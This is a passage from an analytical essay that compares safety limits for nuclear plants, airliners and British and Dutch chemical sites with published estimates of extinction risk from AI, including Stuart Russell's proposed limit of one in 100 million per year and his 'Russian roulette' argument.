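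Designers of new plants aim for a lower risk of core damage. By 1990 American utilities and General Electric had adopted a target of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for their new designs. The NRC welcomed the target but refused to make it a requirement. In 1999 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advised the UN's atomic energy agency, recommended the same figure for future plants and left the target for existing plants at 1 in 10,000. It also wanted designers of future plants to practically eliminate accidents that could cause a large early release of radioactive material, which is more an engineering goal than a numerical limit. According to the NRC's history, calculated risks for new designs are at least 10 times lower than for the reactors now operating.

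### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reform itself and adopt what he called science-based radiation limits. Since then, the way companies demonstrate safety has changed more than the numbers above.

The largest completed change is Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new plants that the NRC published in March 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) keeps a fixed limit on radiation doses in the accidents that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle. A person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area must not receive more than 25 rem during any two hours after such an accident begins. That is about 40 times what an average American receives in a year from all sources. For other accidents, including rarer and more severe ones,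 the applicant must analyze the risk to the public and meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC. The rule gives no figure for these objectives, so a future commission could accept looser or stricter ones without rewriting the rule. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, officials revised an earlier proposal about health objectives before finishing the rule.

Part 53 also forbids a company to rely exclusively on a single engineered feature, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust". A designer therefore cannot satisfy the NRC just by calculating that one safeguard is almost certain to work.

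In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation rules. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the dose limits would stay the same. Those limits set the maximum dose for workers and the public, and ALARA requires operators to keep doses as far below it as is practical. The NRC wants to replace ALARA with a graded approach, in which precautions become stricter as a worker's potential dose approaches the limit. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported that the Energy Department had already dropped ALARA, and that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denied weakening the standard, saying "We're just removing the ambiguity." But without ALARA, an operator that meets the limit has less reason to reduce doses further.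 The NRC had already removed a separate ALARA clause from its draft safety goals for accidents in 1983.

Another of the year's rules applies when a company wants to sell a reactor design commercially after the Energy Department or the Department of War has authorized a demonstration reactor of that design. NRC reviewers may now draw on the department's safety findings from that authorization. None of these measures replaces the 0.1% objectives with a looser figure.

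### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators start from individual failure conditions, which are malfunctions with a particular effect on the aircraft. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would probably kill many people and destroy the aircraft. One example is the loss of all control over an airliner's pitch. American and European rules require any catastrophic failure condition on a large airliner to be "extremely improbable".

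The term "extremely improbable" has legal force, and official guidance on how to comply gives it a number. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) set it at one in a billion or less per flight hour. The FAA kept that figure in *AC 25.1309-1B*, the version now in force, and its European counterpart, EASA, uses it too. Sassofia (2024), a firm that trains aviation staff, repeats EASA's verbal definition of the term as a condition so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type.

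One in a billion looks like a statement about how much danger passengers will accept. In fact regulators derived it from the accident record, in steps that EASA's guidance still recounts:

1. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of these, or one accident per 10 million hours.
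3. Regulators reasoned that new designs should do no worse, so one in 10 million per hour became the target for all of an aircraft's systems together.
4. Nobody can check a total like that until engineers have analyzed every system, so regulators assumed, arbitrarily, that a large aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. They divided the target equally among them.

Dividing 1/10,000,000 by 100 gives one in a billion per hour for each condition. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older version of the European guidance, describes the equal division in step 4. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same calculation and says EASA plans to apply the same figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas.

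The famous limit for a single failure condition is therefore a hundredth of the target for all systems together. If airlines flew 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year each over 30 years (round numbers for illustration), the fleet would fly 90 million hours. A single failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of happening in that time, which fits the definition in words, but a hundred such conditions would together cause about nine accidents. For one aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year, the target for all systems comes to roughly 1 in 3,300 per year, a higher frequency than the American benchmark for core damage at a reactor. This comparison doesn't show that airliners are more dangerous than reactors, since the two events have different consequences and few conditions on a real aircraft sit exactly at the limit. Aviation's limit seems the strictest of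 all partly because it is set per flight hour and per failure condition.

Pilot error and bad weather caused many of the other past accidents, and the one-in-a-billion rule does not set a limit on such accidents. Regulators address them through training, air traffic control and rules on maintenance and operation.

The rule allows a failure condition that might kill a few passengers but not destroy the aircraft to occur up to once in 10 million flight hours, a hundred times as often as a catastrophic one. The limit for a condition that would kill everyone on board is the same whether the aircraft has 50 seats or 500.

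To show compliance, a manufacturer lists how each system could fail, works out which combinations of failures would be catastrophic and calculates how likely each combination is during an average flight. It then divides by the length of the flight in hours to get an average probability per hour. The aircraft must also be able to survive any single failure, however unlikely. Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, engineers were to assume that any single component could fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to design the aircraft so that it could still fly and land safely. Since 2024, the American rule has explicitly prohibited designs in which a single failure could result in a catastrophic failure condition.

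### British chemical sites and the duty to go further

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, divides risk into three regions. Its policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies them to industry in general, including plants that store or process large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The document limits individual risk per year.

The limits for a member of the public match those of the British nuclear scheme. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances, and a risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. Risks between these limits are tolerable, meaning that people put up with them for the sake of the benefits, provided that the operator keeps reducing them where it can. The upper limit for workers is higher, at 1 in 1,000 per year.

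HSE first worked these figures out for nuclear power in the 1980s, after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk asked it to say what level of risk was tolerable. It chose 1 in 1,000 as about the most that any substantial group of workers could face for a large part of their careers. It set the public's ceiling 10 times lower, because the public has the risk imposed on it "in the wider interest of society". HSE argued that a risk of one in a million is tiny beside the risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime. Like the NRC when it chose its thousandth, HSE was comparing a new risk with the risks that people already face. That comparison was not meant for an activity that could end the human race but made no difference to anyone's normal chance of dying in a given year.

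The figures are guidelines that HSE wants inspectors to apply with common sense. The legal duty is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The judges held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. ALARP deliberately favors safety more than an ordinary cost–benefit test does, so a company may have to pay for a measure whose cost exceeds its benefit.

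Suppose 200 people live near a chemical plant and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. A new shut-off valve that halved this risk would prevent 200 × 1/100,000 = 0.002 deaths per year, or 0.05 deaths over 25 years. If the regulator values preventing one death at £2 million, the valve is worth £100,000. If it cost £150,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company would probably still have to install it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If it cost £5 million, fifty times the benefit, the company could refuse. HSE has never fixed the exact ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but in evidence to the Sizewell inquiry it suggested factors from about 2 for low risks to the public up to 10 for high ones.

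In this example the neighbors' risk was a fifth of the unacceptable level from the start, and the company still had to spend money. The British system differs from a simple limit mainly because an operator in the tolerable region can't defend itself by pointing out that its risk is below 1 in 10,000.

Companies that hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances must send the authorities a safety report showing that they have taken all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and to limit the damage from any that happen. More dangerous sites need more detailed reports. A site with few neighbors may rely on established good practice, while one near the top of the tolerable region usually has to calculate its risks.

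### The Dutch one in a million

The Netherlands uses a risk of one in a million per year as an upper limit, whereas Britain uses it as the level at which inspectors stop asking for improvements. A Dutch authority may not allow homes, schools or hospitals where the risk from a nearby chemical site exceeds this limit. Dutch law sets the limit, which binds both the company that wants to expand and the town that wants to build.

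The Dutch define the risk by place. They calculate the chance that an accident at the plant would kill somebody who stood at a given spot all year, outdoors and without protection. A contour around the plant connects the places where this chance is one in a million, and vulnerable buildings must stay outside it. Real people at the contour face a lower risk because they go to work and spend time indoors. Dutch regulations also prescribe the software and most of the failure rates that consultants must use, which makes it harder for a company to lower its calculated risk by choosing favourable assumptions.

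When the Dutch government chose its limit in the 1980s, it started from the age group with the lowest death rate, children from 10 to 14, who had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in any year. It decided that industrial hazards should add no more than 1% to that, or 1 in a million a year. The American, British and Dutch regulators all compared industrial risk with ordinary mortality. Their figures range from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 10,000 because they chose different groups, fractions and purposes, and 1 in a million is no better justified than the others.

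Koessler and colleagues note that American rules for oil and gas facilities similarly protect vulnerable people by setting stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

Individual risk does not measure how many people an accident could kill. If one plant exposes a single farmer to a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, and another plant exposes each of 10,000 townspeople to the same risk, both meet the Dutch limit. Regulators distinguish the two plants by their societal risk, which is the chance per year that an activity kills at least a given number of people in one event.

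They usually draw it as an F–N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N *or more* people. Both axes go up in powers of ten, so one graph can show both frequent accidents that kill one person and extremely rare ones that kill thousands. The idea goes back to F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, who proposed in 1967 that the acceptable frequency of a reactor accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it released.

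Take an imaginary chemical site at which only three accidents are possible:

- A pipe leak that kills 5 people happens 100 times per million years.
- A tank fire that kills 50 happens 9 times per million years.
- A cloud of toxic gas that kills 200 happens once per million years.

The height of the curve at any N, F, is the combined frequency of all the accidents that kill at least N people. All three accidents kill at least 5, so F is 110 per million years at N = 5. Only the fire and the gas cloud kill 50 or more, so F falls to 10 at N = 50. Only the gas cloud kills 200, so F is 1 at N = 200. Beyond that, F is zero.

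A regulator then draws a limit on the same graph and checks whether the curve crosses it. HSE's guideline is a single point: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years (200 times per million years). The guideline goes back to official studies of Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and gas installations in the Thames estuary. The imaginary site's figure is 10 times per million years, so it passes easily, though its owner would still have to show that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable.

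The traditional Dutch guide line is far stricter. It allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years and accidents with 100 or more once in 10 million years. In general the permitted frequency is

F = 0.001 ÷ N²

for accidents that kill at least 10 people. The imaginary site compares with it as follows.

| Deaths (N or more) | Site's frequency per million years | Dutch guide line per million years | Site's frequency as a multiple of the line |
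|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.4 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.025 | 40 |

The same site's risk is well within the British limit but up to 40 times the Dutch guide value. Dutch authorities could still have approved the site because the guide value was never binding, but they would have had to give reasons, such as good access for the fire service or the lack of a safer location. A Dutch planning law that took effect in January 2024 shifted the emphasis to the zones around each site that a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could reach.

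The slope of the line depends on how much a society dislikes large accidents. Squaring N means that an accident with 10 times as many deaths has to be 100 times rarer. On a gentler line, with F proportional to 1 ÷ N, it would have to be only 10 times rarer, so one accident with 100 deaths would count the same as 10 accidents with 10 deaths each. Experts disagree about which slope is right. A steep line allows for the harm a disaster can do by destroying a whole community and not only the people in it. But a regulator who follows it may spend money on preventing one very rare disaster when the same money would have saved more lives if spent on preventing ordinary accidents. At the imaginary site, the pipe leak causes the most expected deaths (500 per million years, against 450 for the fire and 200 for the gas cloud), even though the gas cloud is furthest over the Dutch line.

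Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has a separate target for disasters. Its Safety Assessment Principles, the handbook its inspectors use to judge a plant, say that accidents killing 100 or more people, either immediately or eventually through cancer, should have a total frequency at each site below 1 in 100,000 per year. The regulator's objective is 1 in 10 million. If a site's risk falls between the two figures, its operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, as with a chemical plant in the tolerable region. Once the risk reaches the objective, inspectors needn't press for further reductions, but the operator still has a legal duty to make any that are reasonably practicable.

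Of the limits described here, this one comes closest to the catastrophes that worry AI insiders, because it counts deaths across a whole population and includes those that come years later. It is much stricter than HSE's guideline for other industries. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, that guideline would allow an accident with 100 deaths once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as the nuclear target does. The nuclear target may be stricter because people particularly fear radiation. It may also be stricter because a nuclear accident on that scale would probably force many people to abandon their homes, a harm that a count of deaths leaves out. American safety goals omit that harm too. NRC staff raised the contamination of land in 1997, with Chernobyl as their example, and the commission considered the question again after the 2011 Fukushima accident,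 but it never adopted a goal for it.

### The limits and their units

The table lists each limit with its event and unit. A plant-year or site-year is one year of operation at one plant or site, so an industry's total risk grows with the number of plants or sites.

| Where it applies | Event | Limit or target | Unit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | Prompt death of an average person living within a mile | 1 in 2 million | Per plant-year | Policy goal |
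| US nuclear | Fatal cancer in a person living within 10 miles | 1 in 500,000 | Per plant-year | Policy goal |
| US nuclear | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor-year | Benchmark |
| US nuclear | Large early release of radiation | 1 in 100,000 | Per reactor-year | Benchmark |
| US nuclear | Large release of radiation, never fully defined | 1 in 1 million | Per reactor-year | Guideline in the 1986 policy |
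| New nuclear plants, international | Core damage | 1 in 100,000 | Per plant-year | Expert recommendation |
| Large airliners, US and Europe | One catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1 billion | Per flight hour | Binding in words; the number is in guidance |
| Large airliners, US and Europe | Catastrophic failure of any system | 1 in 10 million | Per flight hour | Target from which regulators derived the limit above |
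| British industry | Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 | Per year | Guideline; unacceptable above this |
| British industry | Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Per year | Guideline; unacceptable above this |
| British industry | Death of a particular person | 1 in 1 million | Per year | Guideline; broadly acceptable below this |
| British major industrial sites | Accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Per site-year | Guideline; intolerable above this |
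| British nuclear | Accident killing 100 or more | 1 in 100,000, with an objective of 1 in 10 million | Per site-year | Regulator's target |
| Dutch chemical sites | Death of a person who is always at one spot | 1 in 1 million | Per year | Binding for homes, schools and hospitals |
| Dutch chemical sites | Accident killing 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | Per site-year | Traditional guide value |
| Dutch chemical sites | Accident killing 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | Per site-year | Traditional guide value |

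## How large the gap is when both are put on one scale

Comparing the estimates with the limits means converting totals into yearly rates or the reverse, and the usual choice is to convert the estimates.

### From a total to a yearly rate

Suppose the danger is the same at every moment, with a rate of *r* per year. The chance of getting through *T* years without a catastrophe is then e^(−*rT*), where e is about 2.718. Someone who puts the total chance of catastrophe at *P* is also saying that the chance of getting through is 1 − *P*. Setting these equal and solving for *r* gives

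*r* = −ln(1 − *P*) ÷ *T*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For Hubinger's estimate, *P* is 10% and *T* is 10 years. The logarithm of 0.9 is −0.1054, so *r* is 0.0105, or 1.05% per year. He wrote "more than 10%", so this is the lowest average rate that fits his words.

Dividing a 10% risk by 10 years gives 1% per year, which is close enough for most purposes, but the shortcut fails for large estimates. If Kokotajlo's 70% covered ten years (he gave no period), the rate would be 12% per year, not 7%. The world can only be destroyed in the tenth year if it has survived the first nine, so the yearly rate must be higher than simple division gives to reach the same total.

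The period usually matters much more than the logarithm:

| Total | Period | Yearly rate | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 1 in 95 |
| 10% | 20 years | 0.53% | 1 in 190 |
| 10% | 30 years | 0.35% | 1 in 285 |
| 20% | 30 years | 0.74% | 1 in 134 |
| 25% | 10 years | 2.9% | 1 in 35 |
| 25% | 30 years | 0.96% | 1 in 104 |
| 25% | 75 years | 0.38% | 1 in 261 |

The second row is the figure Hinton would give to governments. The last three rows all use Amodei's 25%, for which he gave no time period. Choosing 10 years or 75 changes the result by a factor of 7.5.

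Engineers avoid this problem by fixing the time period before they estimate a risk. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, explains that risk assessors in the oil industry typically use one year, which keeps their estimates consistent. Its author used to assess risks at ExxonMobil.

### Each person's risk of death

If AI kills everyone, it kills each particular person. A person's chance of dying because of AI is therefore at least as high as the chance of extinction, and regulators' limits on individual risk apply to it directly. Hubinger's 1.05% per year is

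- about 100 times the British ceiling for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 per year;
- about 10,000 times one in a million per year, which is the Dutch limit and the level that Britain considers broadly acceptable;
- about a million times the one in 100 million per year that Russell proposed for extinction.

Only the last of these is a limit on extinction. The others treat extinction purely as a personal risk, like living beside a refinery.

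TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, puts the yearly risk of death from mountain climbing at about 1 in 100. Everyone alive faces roughly the same risk on Hubinger's estimate. The chapter also calculates that a permanent added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year would shorten a person's life expectancy by 117 days, and a risk of 1 in a million would shorten it by about a day.

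Aircraft risk limits are set per flight hour. A year has 8,766 hours, so 1.05% per year is about 1.2 in a million per hour. That is 1,200 times the limit of one in a billion for a single catastrophic failure condition, but only 12 times the target of one in 10 million for all of an airliner's systems together. A passenger who spent a whole year in flight on an airliner that exactly met this target would face a risk of about 0.09%. Real passengers face much less, partly because they spend only a small part of the year in the air.

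### Counting the deaths

Limits on individual risk ignore how many people die together, so the comparison also needs the limits on societal risk. In the general form that TU Delft gives, the frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people must not exceed

*C* ÷ *N*^α

where *C* sets the height of the line and α its steepness. The Dutch line has *C* = 0.001 and α = 2. Britain has only the one point, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors of major chemical sites to assume that it lay on a line with a slope of −1 (α = 1). That makes *C* equal to 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01.

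Extending both lines to the whole human population, about 8.2 billion people, gives these results:

| | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.01 ÷ N | 0.001 ÷ N² |
| Permitted frequency of 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 per year | 1 in 2.5 million per year |
| Permitted frequency of 8.2 billion deaths | About 10⁻¹² per year | About 10⁻²³ per year |
| Hubinger's rate as a multiple of that | About 9 billion | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

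The British figure is equivalent to one event every 820 billion years, which is about 60 times the age of the universe. Extending the same line in the other direction, to a single death, gives a limit of 1 in 100 per year. Hubinger's estimate therefore puts the yearly chance of human extinction at about the British limit for an accident that kills one person.

These huge multiples prove little. At 50 deaths the Dutch line is 500 times as strict as the British one. At 8.2 billion deaths it is 82 billion times as strict, and all of that increase comes from squaring *N*. Dutch regulators use that exponent for places such as chemical plants and filling stations, and nobody chose it with extinction in mind.

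Regulators also don't apply their chosen slopes consistently. *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis on these criteria, points out that the government's industrial policy gives each death more weight in a large accident, while its cost-benefit analyses for flood defenses count each death equally. HSE told its inspectors that recent research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight and that expected deaths were a better guide. It also said that it did not, at the time, enforce reductions in purely societal risks, so a company that exceeded the British line might not have been ordered to reduce its risk.

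The extrapolation also spans a factor of 164 million, from 50 deaths to 8.2 billion, and the kind of harm changes over that range. On an F–N graph, an accident that kills 99% of humanity sits almost exactly where extinction does, although some 80 million people would survive the accident and could rebuild. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* says that the regulator gives more weight to hazards that could affect future generations. The regulator does this through judgment, because a count of present deaths leaves those generations out, and it warns that numerical estimates used by themselves can mislead.

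A limit of 10⁻¹² would also be impractical, because no safety analysis could demonstrate that anything met it. The NRC's advisers doubted that engineers could demonstrate core damage frequencies much below 1 in 10,000 per year, which is 100 million times higher.

Under both lines, a larger accident has to be rarer. A regulator who used them would therefore still want the limit for extinction to be well below the limit for one person's death, but could not use them to work out how far below.

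### Russell's one in 100 million

Russell tried to answer that question with a figure he had already given several times in December 2025, before the conference in Munich. He was on the panel that graded AI companies on safety for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In a statement for the index, he asked for proof that the companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, in which he said that the human race would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year.

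He explained the number most fully in a podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). He said people have decided to live with a one-in-a-million chance per year that a nuclear plant melts down, and in some cases operators can get the risk down to one in 10 million. He argued that the limit for extinction must be lower still, because extinction is much worse than a meltdown. He also cited the background risk of extinction from giant asteroids, which he put at roughly one in 500 million to one in a billion per year. "So let's say we settle on 100 million," he concluded. This is a round number chosen from a range, and figures as low as one in a trillion had come up earlier in the conversation.

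Russell's starting point, an acceptable meltdown risk of 1 in 10 million, is 1,000 times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage and 100 times stricter than the international recommendation for new plants. He gave the figure in a newspaper interview the same month, Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. On the podcast he recalled that reactors "started out, I think, one in 10,000 years" and that engineers had since improved on this by a factor of 100 or 1,000. He seems to have treated the risk that designers calculate for their best plants, which is an estimate, as a requirement. The strictest reactor target already described, Britain's objective for accidents that kill 100 or more people, is also 1 in 10 million.

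Russell sets the limit for human extinction 10 to 100 times lower than the limit for a meltdown. Correcting his starting point to the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year gives an extinction limit of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. Hubinger's estimate would still exceed that limit by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but hardly anybody would call the limit cautious.

Russell tightens the limit far too little in moving from meltdown to extinction. Even the worst nuclear accidents leave almost everybody alive. He said on the podcast that Chernobyl may have killed tens of thousands of people indirectly. If a large early release of radiation kills 20,000 people, extinction would kill 410,000 times as many. The American benchmark for such releases is one per 100,000 reactor-years. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the deaths, the limit for extinction would be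 about 1 in 41 billion per year, 400 times stricter than Russell's. One of his two departures from the nuclear rules makes his limit stricter and the other makes it looser, so the limit is harder to dismiss as extreme than its derivation suggests, although the nuclear rules don't imply it.

The event he refers to also varies. His statement for the Future of Life Institute concerns loss of control, his testimony concerns extinction, and on the podcast he asked for proof that the risk of "extinction or loss of control" was below the limit. People might survive a loss of control, so the same limit is stricter when it covers both.

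Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Whether this is right depends on the period the risk covers, which he did not give. Compared with a limit of one in 100 million per year, a 10% chance of extinction is about a million times too high if it covers ten years and 100,000 times too high if it covers a century. His range is therefore reasonable for a 10% estimate, but he also suggested one in a billion as a possible limit, which would make the gap ten times larger.

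On the podcast he compared the limit with a chief executive's estimate of 25% and said the companies were off by "multiple millions". Dividing 25% by one in 100 million gives 25 million, but that divides a total risk by a yearly one. Converted to a yearly rate, the estimate is 2.9 million times the limit if it covers ten years and about 380,000 times the limit if it covers 75. "Multiple millions" implies at least two million, which would require the estimate to cover about 14 years or less.

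### Lower estimates

Many people who have thought about the subject give lower estimates than Hubinger, which would narrow the gap. According to Hadshar, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, while the experts who took part gave 3%.

More recent figures cover a less extreme event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey about AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and machines match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The estimate is 2% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant.

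| Estimate | Yearly rate | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 | Multiple of 1 in a million | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: extinction, 10% in 10 years | 1.05% | 105 | 10,500 | 1,050,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress: over 10% of people die, 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 14 | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| Grace and colleagues: extinction or similar, 5% in 100 years | 0.051% | 5 | 510 | 51,000 |
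| Tournament experts: extinction, 3% by 2100 | 0.039% | 4 | 390 | 39,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress: over 10% of people die, 2% by 2100 | 0.027% | 3 | 270 | 27,000 |
| Superforecasters: extinction, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.0049% | 0.5 | 49 | 4,900 |

The superforecasters' rate, about 5 in 100,000 per year, is half the British ceiling. If they were right and AI were a chemical plant, HSE would put the risk to each neighbor in its tolerable region. The same risk would be about 50 times the Dutch limit for allowing a school next door.

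The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled, from 0.38% to over 1.5%, when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. A risk of 1.5% works out to about 2 in 10,000 per year, which is double the British ceiling. Many people at AI companies would consider that assumption very cautious. The Diary Of A CEO lists predictions from five company leaders, and the latest is 2035.

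The two estimates from 2026 need adjusting to measure individual risk, because most people might survive the event. If it killed just over a tenth of the population, each person's risk would be about a tenth of the rate in the table. That is 1.4 in 10,000 per year with rapid progress, slightly above the British ceiling, and 2.7 in 100,000 per year with slow progress, below the ceiling.

Whether AI exceeds the safety limits of other industries therefore depends on the limit. Hubinger's estimate is above the British ceiling, but the superforecasters' is below it. Every estimate in the table is above one in a million per year, and the superforecasters' estimate would have to be about 50 times too high for the actual risk to fall within that limit.

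### Danger concentrated in one transition

All these rates spread the risk evenly over time, which many insiders do not expect. If Hubinger's 10% all fell in one year of the coming decade, the risk would be 10% in that year, or 1,000 times the British ceiling, and zero in the other nine. If it all fell in one week, even a yearly rate would describe it poorly.

Comparing total risks makes more sense for a danger that people face once. A chemical plant that ran for 40 years exactly at the British ceiling would expose a neighbor to a total risk of 0.4%. A 10% risk from a single transition to superintelligence is 25 times that. If the plant's risk were one in a million per year, the neighbor's total would be 0.004%, and the transition would be 2,500 times as dangerous. Both multiples are a quarter of those in the yearly comparison, because the plant's risk adds up over 40 years and Hubinger's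 estimate covers only 10.

MIRI recounts that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, decided he would leave if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was higher than 3 in a million. His limit applied to the total risk of extinction from one event, so estimates of the total risk of extinction from AI can be compared with it directly. An estimate of 10 percent is about 33,000 times Compton's limit.

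Treating the danger as a single event assumes that people who survive the transition are safe afterwards. Russell disagrees. In his interview with Whitworth, he compared superintelligence to an airplane that takes off with the whole world on board and never lands, so it has to work perfectly forever. If the risk continued at 1.05% per year, the chance of extinction within a century would be 65%. At one in 100 million per year, it would be one in a million.

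In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe, assuming rapid progress, at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These figures imply a risk of about 0.2% per year until 2050 and 0.1% per year after that, with no single year standing out. But the medians would still look smooth if every expert expected one especially dangerous year and they disagreed about its date.

### One plant and a whole technology

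A reactor limit covers the yearly risk from one reactor, while Hubinger's estimate covers the total risk from every AI system that any company or government builds in the next decade. MIRI gives this difference as a reason not to take such comparisons at face value.

For core damage, counting all the world's reactors instead of one makes the gap much smaller. The world has roughly 400 power reactors. If each one just met Russell's limit of one in a million per year, the chance of a meltdown somewhere would be about 1 in 2,500 per year, and Hubinger's 1.05% would be 26 times that instead of 10,000 times. If each one just met the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year, the world could expect a core damage accident every 25 years, nearly four times as often as Hubinger's estimate implies for extinction. Frequency alone therefore cannot be what makes a 1.05% annual chance of extinction unacceptable.

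Individual risk is much less affected. Few people live close enough to several reactors for the risks to add up, so a limit for one plant comes close to limiting a neighbor's total risk from the industry. A superintelligence that killed everyone would do so wherever they lived, so each person bears the risk from every AI company. Dividing Hubinger's 1.05% equally among, say, five leading companies gives each 0.21% per year, still 21 times the British ceiling. Each company's share would fall below the ceiling only if the risk were divided equally among more than 100 companies.

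For the Dutch method of limiting societal risk, TU Delft describes a proposal to start with a limit for the whole country and divide it among the places where the activity happens, so that each installation's limit gets stricter as the number of installations grows. The industrial line, with its *C* of 0.001, corresponds to 1,000 independent installations. If AI counted as a single installation, the same formula would give a *C* of 1, and the permitted frequency would be 1,000 times higher at every number of deaths. For extinction, it would rise from about 10⁻²³ to 10⁻²⁰ per year, which makes no practical difference.

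For smaller disasters, the result can depend on whether the risk limit is counted for one site or for many. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, which is about 3.9% per year. HSE's guideline for one industrial site also concerns 50 deaths, so this comparison needs no extrapolation, and the forecast is about 200 times the guideline's 1 in 5,000. But a country with 1,000 sites that each just met the guideline could expect such an accident every five years, or 20% per year, which is five times the forecast for AI across the world.

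## The Russian roulette argument

In December 2025, on The Diary Of A CEO, Russell said of AI companies' chief executives: "They are playing Russian roulette with every human being." He pictured them coming into people's houses without permission, putting a gun to the children's heads and pulling the trigger. He said everyone might die, and the executives might get incredibly rich. "Did they ask us?" he said. "No." This is his most quoted criticism of AI companies, and it doesn't include a risk limit.

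In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he used the same comparison to criticize governments. AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* quotes him as calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play roulette with everyone on earth. He also said he believed that the head of each main AI company wanted to "disarm", but that investors would fire anyone who did so alone. The February version therefore puts much of the blame on governments, since only they could stop all the companies at once.

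The argument has four premises:

1. The people developing advanced AI believe that its chance of killing everyone is comparable to one loaded chamber in six, or 16.7%.
2. The people who would die have not consented to the risk.
3. Nobody may impose such a chance of death on others without their consent.
4. A government that allows companies to impose it fails in its duty.

The second premise is the easiest to accept, since no company has asked. People can reasonably dispute the others.

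### What the developers believe

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a chance of more than one in ten, and Amodei's 25% is one in four, compared with one in six in Russian roulette. Russell said on the podcast that the odds were worse than roulette's even by the developers' own figures. This is true of Amodei's estimate only if the whole 25% refers to extinction. It is true of Musk's estimate of 20% (which Russell cited as 30%), but not of the 10% that Musk also gave. In the testimony that PC Gamer quotes, Russell also placed Pichai and Hassabis in the same range, though neither seems to have published a number. A few developers have therefore given odds similar to roulette's, while others have given lower odds or none.

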